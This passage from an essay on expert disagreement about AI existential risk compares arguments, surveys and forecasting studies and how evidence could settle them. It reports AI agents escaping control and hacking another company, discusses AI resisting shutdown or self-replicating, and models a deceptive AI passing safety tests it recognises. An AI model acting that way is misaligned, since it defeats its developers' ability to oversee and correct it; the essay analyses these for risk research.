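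### LeCun against Yampolskiy, claim by claim

The categories overlap in the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy. Koçak and colleagues find seven clashes between the two men's arguments and call three of them roots.

One root is a forecast about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. According to the analysis, four other clashes depend on this one:

- whether adding guardrails step by step can make AI permanently safe
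- whether developers can reliably make AI obey people
- whether better AI is also safer AI
- whether AI safety is more like improving a jet engine or building a perpetual motion machine

Another source of disagreement is whether people could recover from an AI failure. LeCun thinks they could, because he expects well-behaved AI to stop rogue AI, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. The last source is whether experience with past technologies applies to AI. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that this record doesn't apply to a danger nobody survives.

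The forecast is about where AI is heading, while the causal and factual roots of the disagreement are about protections, though not about how well existing ones work. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about every past countermeasure and still disagree about whether history is a good guide to superintelligence. They also have little to dispute about today's chatbots, since LeCun himself says that language models are not controllable.

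The choice of root disagreements is also open to question. Even if Yampolskiy came to accept that AI would advance gradually, he would still think that nobody can verify a self-modifying system with complete certainty, so he would still doubt that developers can make it obey forever. The disagreement over obedience therefore seems to be a separate root disagreement, and it is about protections.

The percentages depend on thousands of similar judgements by language models. Two doctoral students checked whether the models had extracted the arguments properly, and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They did not check whether the models had correctly identified contradictions and roots.

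Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by how guests expected events to unfold. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Five argued that AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat. Only four relied mainly on human oversight and safeguards, although a few others mentioned related protections, such as rival AI systems keeping each other in check.

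Among the pessimists, twelve speakers feared that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate or displace humanity, and nine argued that AI was advancing faster than safety. The optimists on this podcast doubted the danger more often than they praised the protections. But some of them spoke years before today's models existed and may have changed their minds since.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He had emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

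Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a *controllable tool* tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People who see AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and to think AI researchers should worry about catastrophe.

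Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

How much people trust an off switch as a protection depends on what they expect AI to become. A tool with no goals has no reason to resist being turned off, but an agent might have a reason. Two experts could agree that the switch works on today's systems but disagree about whether it will work on later ones. Field's two clusters therefore suggest that some disagreements about protections come from different expectations about where AI is heading.

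Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so differences in familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

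The link was clearer for *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew the term well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. His data can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The survey also included about ten safety researchers, most of whom he found through a safety fellowship. They knew the safety terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced much of the correlation between familiarity and worry by themselves.

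Field's experiment gives the idea little support. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including an extract from Aschenbrenner and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them changed people's views significantly. A short text can't teach much, but FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views either.

### An evening at Harvard

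In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found that newcomers can change their minds quickly. In March 2026, Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour.

Of the 89 people who answered the same questions before and afterwards, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

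Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments were no more or less worried than those who knew little. This differs from Field's result, but the two groups were hardly comparable, since the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him.

People answering the question had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes most laws and treaties from the forecast. Someone who answered 70% could still be an optimist if they expected governments to intervene. The study therefore shows how an audience reacted to arguments about where AI leads without such intervention, but gives very little evidence of whether they trusted governments to intervene.

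### Long arguments and base rates

If more information doesn't bring people together, they may differ in how they use it. FRI found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting. Koçak and colleagues' podcast data show a slight difference in the same direction. Across all the AI risks they studied, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 claims and optimistic ones on 5.47.

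One reader who commented on FRI's summary thought this might reflect what each side has to argue rather than a taste for theory. A sceptic can point to the historical record, since nobody has built AGI and no technology has wiped out humanity. Someone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, which takes more steps.

Another reader answered that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for their length, and that when an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record, that is strong evidence that it isn't good enough. This is a fair reason for pessimists to lower their confidence. But superforecasters mostly earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has tested them on events at the end of the century.

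It is also unclear which side's argument depends on more things happening. According to a third reader, the first point in the concerned group's summary of its own position was that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". The sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. Each group may therefore have believed that the other was relying on an unlikely series of events. The omission also casts some doubt on FRI's conclusion that the groups understood each other well.

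Both groups used *base rates*, or how often something has happened in similar cases, but they chose different ones. The sceptics pointed to how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group pointed to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared.

The choice between these precedents resembles Field's division between tools and agents. The history of technology is fairly reassuring, and it is the right comparison if AI is another technology, but it is much less relevant if AI is more like a new species. Because the dispute is about which past cases to count, counting them more carefully cannot settle it.

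Precedent can mislead people about capabilities. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it isn't evidence of how often capable AI will have dangerous goals.

Some disputes are about what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues compared the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky and found two root disagreements. Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory. Yudkowsky describes a specific way in which an AI could deceive its operators, find security flaws and escape. Better protections would not resolve this dispute, and faster progress might not either, unless the two men first agreed on what those developments would show.

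### Peers, employers and temperament

People may also adopt the views of those around them. For both of FRI's groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be conformity, but somebody who can't check every technical argument may also reasonably treat the judgement of well-informed colleagues as evidence. However, if a hundred people all trust the same few colleagues, their views can be mistaken for a hundred independent opinions.

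Self-interest could affect both sides. A reader of FRI's summary noted that if people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, which may make their own arguments seem more convincing to them. Superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. Commercial interests encourage optimism, and Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. The data don't show whether those guests were protecting their businesses or knew more about how companies use AI.

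Personality is the most speculative explanation. FRI's sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. These traits might influence which arguments people find plausible, but FRI leaves this to future research.

Even a complete psychological explanation would not show who is right, because a careful, independent thinker can get a forecast wrong when someone who adopts their friends' view gets it right. But if people partly follow their peers, the 11 sceptics who stayed sceptical and the 11 worried experts who stayed worried provide weaker evidence about AI than 22 independent judgements would.

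## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

An observation favours one view over another only if the first view made it more likely. If an optimist and a pessimist both expected AI agents to escape from a test this year, even an alarming escape gives neither of them a reason to concede.

How strong the evidence is depends on how much likelier one view made it. The easiest way to calculate its effect is with odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, because 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. The rule is:

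new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

The table applies this rule to the two groups in FRI's eight-week collaboration. At the end, their median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%.

| Evidence | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points |
| 5 times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 56% | 0.6% | 55 points |
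| 200 times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 98% | 19% | 79 points |
| 5 times likelier if it isn't | 5% | 0.02% | 5 points |

Evidence that is five times as likely if the pessimist view is true multiplies both people's odds on that view by five, but it leaves them much further apart in percentage points, so an onlooker might think they had stopped listening to each other. The sceptic would need evidence roughly 200 times as likely under the pessimist view to reach about 20%, and by then the concerned person would be almost certain of it.

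Several weaker observations can together provide strong evidence. Suppose four observations are each five times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Together they are 625 times more likely, but only if they are independent. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped in July and again in September. If one weakness in the company's controls explains both escapes, the second adds much less evidence than the first.

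Agreeing on the number is harder. LeCun blames the Hugging Face attack on badly designed sandboxes, which a careless company could build whether or not catastrophe is coming, so the attack gives him little reason to raise his odds of catastrophe. Hinton, who compares the summer's incidents to Three Mile Island, presumably would raise his. People can therefore agree on every fact about an incident, and on how to do the calculation, and still draw different conclusions.

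### Questions that could change minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. In the collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues and their participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

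They scored the questions in two ways. *Value of information* measures how much one person should expect to learn from the answer. If C is the event and U is the catastrophe, it is:

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far the answer moves the person's estimate from an old value *p* to a new value *q*:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

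If the answer would not change the estimate, D is zero. A question scores well only if the event has a reasonable chance of happening and the answer would change the estimate substantially.

For example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. She can expect to learn about 2% as much from this question as she would from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The questions that ranked highest for the concerned group as a whole were about as informative. When the researchers instead took each person's own best question, the median was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

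Sceptics could not have expected to change their minds much, because anyone who expects to become more worried should already have raised their estimate of the risk. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much the answer to a question should narrow the disagreement between two people. The question that scored highest was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

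| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The method combines the two people's forecasts of the event into a single chance of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of 21 to 22 points, about 5% smaller than today's. This was the median result among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

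If evaluators did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more. The expected agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried if 2030 arrives without such a finding. Most of the sceptics would become more worried if the abilities were found, but few of them expected that. Among the concerned participants, some thought a positive finding would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner, and others found it reassuring that evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

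Many popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe on learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% a year until 2030, or that the US government had made testing compulsory before AI systems are deployed. The concerned group put the chance of compulsory testing by 2030 at 80%, and the sceptics put it at 10%. The outcome will be evidence of which group better predicted American regulation, but it won't settle their disagreement about catastrophe.

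Answers to such hypothetical questions are also unstable. One question imagined two AI-caused disasters within three years, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second ten times as bad. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe in that case at 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People evidently find it hard to say in advance what would change their minds, so a 5% narrowing is a rough guess.

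### Has 2026 answered the best question?

Summaries of the best question leave out conditions that matter for judging recent events. It resolves as "yes" if, by 31 December 2030, there is credible evidence that METR (then called ARC Evals) or a project with similar goals has concluded that state-of-the-art models have all three of these abilities:

- They can make detailed, workable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human intervention.
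- They can independently obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to operate and replicate.
- They can successfully resist attempts to shut them down when they are running outside a controlled environment.

The models have to show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. Evaluators decide what counts as effective by their own standards. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts will try to establish what most of them believe.

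The incidents of 2026 do not meet these terms. Agents that break into other companies' systems have shown some ability to obtain digital resources, which partly meets the condition about resources. But none of the investigations described earlier concluded that the agents could plan their own replication. The condition about shutdown is even further from being met, because OpenAI and the AI Security Institute both stopped their agents, and the institute's had not tried to break out of the sandbox.

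That is not a "no" either, because agents that never tried to avoid being switched off might have been able to. The question stays open for four more years, and a definite answer depends on evaluators testing for all three abilities in realistic conditions.

The answer to a less prominent question from the same study is much closer to "yes". The question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems, which had cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system showed "power-seeking behavior". Qualifying behaviours include hacking on its own initiative and trying to get round its developers' limits. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then contained them and paused some training. A strict judge might say that stopping some running agents is different from disabling the system.

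Suppose a generous judge ruled that the event had happened. The median sceptic had given it a 5% chance and said that, if it happened, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%. The median concerned participant had given it a 30% chance and said they would then put the risk at 30%. So an event that the sceptics thought unlikely, and that arguably happened within about three years, would leave the two groups further apart than they started.

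### Explaining the evidence away

People can also protect a forecast by reinterpreting evidence against it. At the workshop on automated AI research described earlier, Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain contrary evidence as temporary.

When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress may see a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress may blame poor software tools and predict that the models will catch up quickly once the tools improve.

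When AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, people can also interpret this in two ways. People who expect fast progress think each automated task helps automate the next. People who expect slow progress may answer that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle sooner. If nobody has hit a serious obstacle yet, there may be none, or it may be a little further on.

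Both replies could be right, so dismissing them as excuses would be unfair. They can be tested if people make them before the result is known and attach a number and a date. Someone who blames the software tools could predict how well the models will use a computer a year after better tools arrive. If the models then do worse than predicted, the explanation has failed a test, and its author will find it harder to replace it with another.

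The workshop's participants still wanted better data, and proposed three kinds of indicator:

- *General abilities.* These include completing tasks that take people a long time, coping with "messy" tasks whose goals are unclear, and learning new facts and skills on the job. Toner and colleagues consider all three especially valuable to measure, but only the length of tasks especially easy to measure now.
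- *Tests of AI research skills.* They picture a ladder that runs from engineering to conducting experiments, then to coming up with ideas, and finally to setting a research strategy. They knew of tests for the two lower rungs but none for the two upper ones.
- *Signs from inside AI companies.* Among the most valuable are the size of the tasks that staff hand over to AI, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. The measurements and the impressions are also among the easiest to collect. So is the delay between using a model internally and releasing it, but Toner and colleagues don't mark that as especially valuable.

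AI could fully automate research only after mastering the top rungs of the ladder, but evidence of progress on those rungs might appear only shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each lower rung to the next. That would give some warning, although the higher rungs may be much further apart.

Evidence from inside companies reflects real work, but it tends to arrive late, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. It is also usually vague. One exception would be the share of computing power that a company spends on experiments designed mainly by AI. Because such experiments are expensive, that share would show how much the company trusts the AI's judgement.

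All these indicators concern speed, so even rapid acceleration would support only what pessimists expect about capabilities.

### Evidence that hardly discriminates

The most common argument from experience is that AI has not caused a catastrophe so far. But a few years without one barely help to decide between Anna's view, that the risk is a constant 0.1% a year, and Ben's, that it starts there and doubles every year. One quiet year favours neither view, because both put the first year's risk at 0.1%. The chance of five quiet years is 99.5% on Anna's view and 96.9% on Ben's, so someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give Anna's a probability of 50.7% and Ben's 49.3%.

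Quiet years are better evidence against Clara, who thinks the risk is already 5% a year. On her view, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is only 77%. Experience can therefore count against people who say today's AI is very dangerous, but it takes much longer to count against people who say the danger is growing. Ten quiet years would be 3.6 times as likely on Anna's view as on Ben's, but if Ben is right, the world has only a 28% chance of getting through them without a catastrophe.

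Small incidents are weak evidence for either view because almost everyone expected some. LeCun, for example, says that some guardrails will be wrong and that people will fix them. A rising count of incidents may also mean only that companies are running more agents. If incidents went from ten in a thousand runs to twenty in ten thousand, the count would double but the rate would fall from 1% to 0.2%.

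High test scores do little to tell the two views apart when both sides expected them. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* writers all thought that one system might beat the best humans on a long list of standard tests by 2027 or 2028. In the collaboration, the concerned group's median forecast was a 65% chance that AI would reliably write long, bug-free programs by 2030, and the sceptics' was 70%. Success at this would therefore hardly count against the sceptics' view.

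Good behaviour in safety tests ought to be better evidence, but it becomes much weaker evidence if models can recognise the tests. Suppose a safe model passes 99% of tests, while a deceptive model passes every test it recognises and half of the rest. If the deceptive model recognises 20% of tests, it will pass 60% of them, and a safe model is 1.65 times as likely to pass. If it recognises 90%, it will pass 95%, and a safe model is only 1.04 times as likely to pass.

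Running more tests doesn't solve this problem if the model recognises them all as tests in the same way. A failure is more informative than a pass, but a model that knows it is being tested may also misbehave because it thinks the scenario is fictional. Testers would learn most from situations that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, such as samples of its real work.

### Observations that would help more

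Better evidence comes from measuring successive models in the same way and tracking what changes. In the table, the optimist expects protections to keep up with AI, while the pessimist expects AI to outgrow them.

| Observation | Optimist expects | Pessimist expects | Measurable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of unsanctioned behaviour as models improve | It falls, including when models don't know that anyone is watching | It rises, or falls only where models expect to be watched | Partly. Testers can compare models, but have no long series under constant conditions |
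| When people catch failures | Earlier, and usually inside the company | Later, and more often after outsiders suffer harm | Partly. Known incidents have dates, but undiscovered ones don't |
| Whether safety methods carry over to stronger models | They keep working with small repairs | They work up to some level of ability, then several fail together | Yes for existing models, no for AI far more capable than people |
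| Whether automated AI R&D speeds progress up | Other bottlenecks limit the gain | Each gain brings the next one sooner | Partly. Companies hold most of the data |
| How quickly institutions respond | Repairs and rules speed up at least as much as AI development | The delay stays the same while development speeds up | Yes for individual incidents and laws, but with no common measure |

A fall in unsanctioned behaviour would be convincing only if testers kept the tools, tasks and supervision the same. They would also have to compare successive models from one developer, because the differences between developers are large. The pessimists' prediction in this row is partly shielded from refutation, because they can always say that a well-behaved model had detected that it was being monitored. Testers could limit this problem by asking pessimists beforehand which hidden checks they would accept.

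Detection delays fell across the incidents of 2026, from about three months at Anthropic to nine days at OpenAI and three days at the AI Security Institute. This may not show that detection is improving, because the three organisations had different kinds of monitoring and everybody was on the alert by late July. The trend would be stronger evidence if it continued at a single company after public attention had moved on.

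Developers could test whether safety methods carry over to new models by choosing a method in advance and applying it unchanged to the next few models. Suppose an optimist gives the method an 80% chance of still working after three generations, and a pessimist gives it 40%. Success would double the odds that the optimist is right, and failure would triple the odds that the pessimist is. The numbers are invented, but evidence of that strength could accumulate within a few years.

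A success would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect methods to work on systems too weak to take over and to fail on the first system strong enough to do so, so they might put the chance of success at 75%. Their view is harder to test than the ordinary pessimist's because its predictions are nearly the same as the optimists' until late in the process. Each success would still count slightly against their view, and the evidence should eventually add up over a long run of successes with increasingly powerful systems.

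Acceleration and institutional response are most informative when considered together. A company that doubles its pace of research has kept up if it also halves its repair time, and has fallen behind if it doesn't. An optimist should also be more worried if several protections fail at once than if the same number fail separately, because the case for layered safeguards depends on the layers having different weaknesses.

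### What would refute "assured" or "sufficient"?

Building superintelligence with present methods would be the obvious test of the claim that doing so would certainly kill everyone, but nobody should run that test. If the claim is true, no one would survive to record the result. If people never build such a system, their survival won't be evidence against the claim, because it won't have been tested.

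Its premises are easier to test. One is that training doesn't let developers choose an AI's goals. That premise would look much weaker if researchers could inspect a new model, predict how it would behave when offered real power, and be right across several increasingly capable generations. Another is that a hostile AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. A system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon has less reason to wait, since it may never get a better chance. If such systems had real opportunities to escape and consistently didn't take them, it would be harder to explain their good behavior as waiting.

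The concerned participants in the collaboration named discoveries that would reassure them. Their median estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if experts they trusted agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution to alignment. It would fall to 8% if researchers built a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed, and convincingly explained why it wouldn't. Several said the explanation mattered most, because it would mean people had begun to understand these systems.

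People who are nearly certain need far more evidence than that. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is odds of about 10,000 to 1. To fall below 50%, he would need six independent observations, each five times more likely if he is wrong than if he is right, which would bring him to about 39%. The same applies to overconfident sceptics. One participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire, put the risk at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. She would need thirteen such observations to rise above 50%, and may well run out of time to collect them.

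The claim that protections will be sufficient is easier to refute in principle, because one existential catastrophe would disprove it. Finding out sooner is difficult because an optimist who says that people will improve protections as needed can treat every failure as a reason for the next improvement, which may be reasonable for a while.

Optimism would stop being reasonable if the same kind of failure kept returning in more capable models after each repair, if agents stayed out of their developers' control for weeks despite a determined effort to stop them, or if a near miss ended well only by luck. OpenAI's escapes in July and September, followed by more in its own tests, are a mild version of the recurring failure. Optimists who think three instances are too few could say how many would be enough.

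The median estimate among FRI's sceptics of the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities described above, and to 1.3% after the two escalating disasters. A thirteenfold increase is large, but they would still be almost 99% confident that AI would not cause such a catastrophe. They could reasonably remain that confident, because a disaster that kills 100,000 people is still a long way from extinction and might lead governments to act. But the next few years probably won't turn these sceptics into pessimists.

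### Who has forecast better so far?

The forecasters' past accuracy might settle the dispute if events don't. In 2022, before the collaboration, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

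The tournament also included shorter-term questions, partly to find out whether people's near-term accuracy is linked to their long-term forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had resolved. The superforecasters and the subject experts had done about equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

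A tie gives outsiders no reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over the other's. It is also evidence against the idea that the experts were simply poor forecasters who had frightened themselves, or that superforecasters knew too little about the subjects to have useful opinions. But the questions covered four subjects and the experts came from different fields, so the overall result is a poor guide to who understands AI best.

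Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one question. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The superforecasters' larger error makes their forecasts of slow progress less credible, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answers. The error matters less for forecasts of catastrophe, since the sceptics in the later collaboration expected very capable AI this century and still thought it unlikely to destroy humanity.

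Individual pessimists have made mistakes about timing as well. Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later and then earlier again, and Cotra's January 2026 forecast of AI's time horizon looked too low within two months. These records help show who predicts capabilities well, but they provide almost no evidence about which systems will turn against people, because no forecast of that kind has resolved.

The long time horizon is another problem. In one large forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days, whereas the dispute about AI concerns the whole century. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead did better than simple extrapolation from the past on some types of question, but were much less accurate than when forecasting up to two years ahead. Nobody knows how much further accuracy falls over 75 years.

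Most of the collaboration's questions will resolve by the end of 2030, when one group may turn out to have predicted the decade much better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should then trust that group about 2100. That should depend on what the group predicted correctly. If it correctly predicted whether safety methods would still work on stronger models, people would have some reason to trust it on alignment. Correct forecasts of test scores or economic growth would give them very little reason to.
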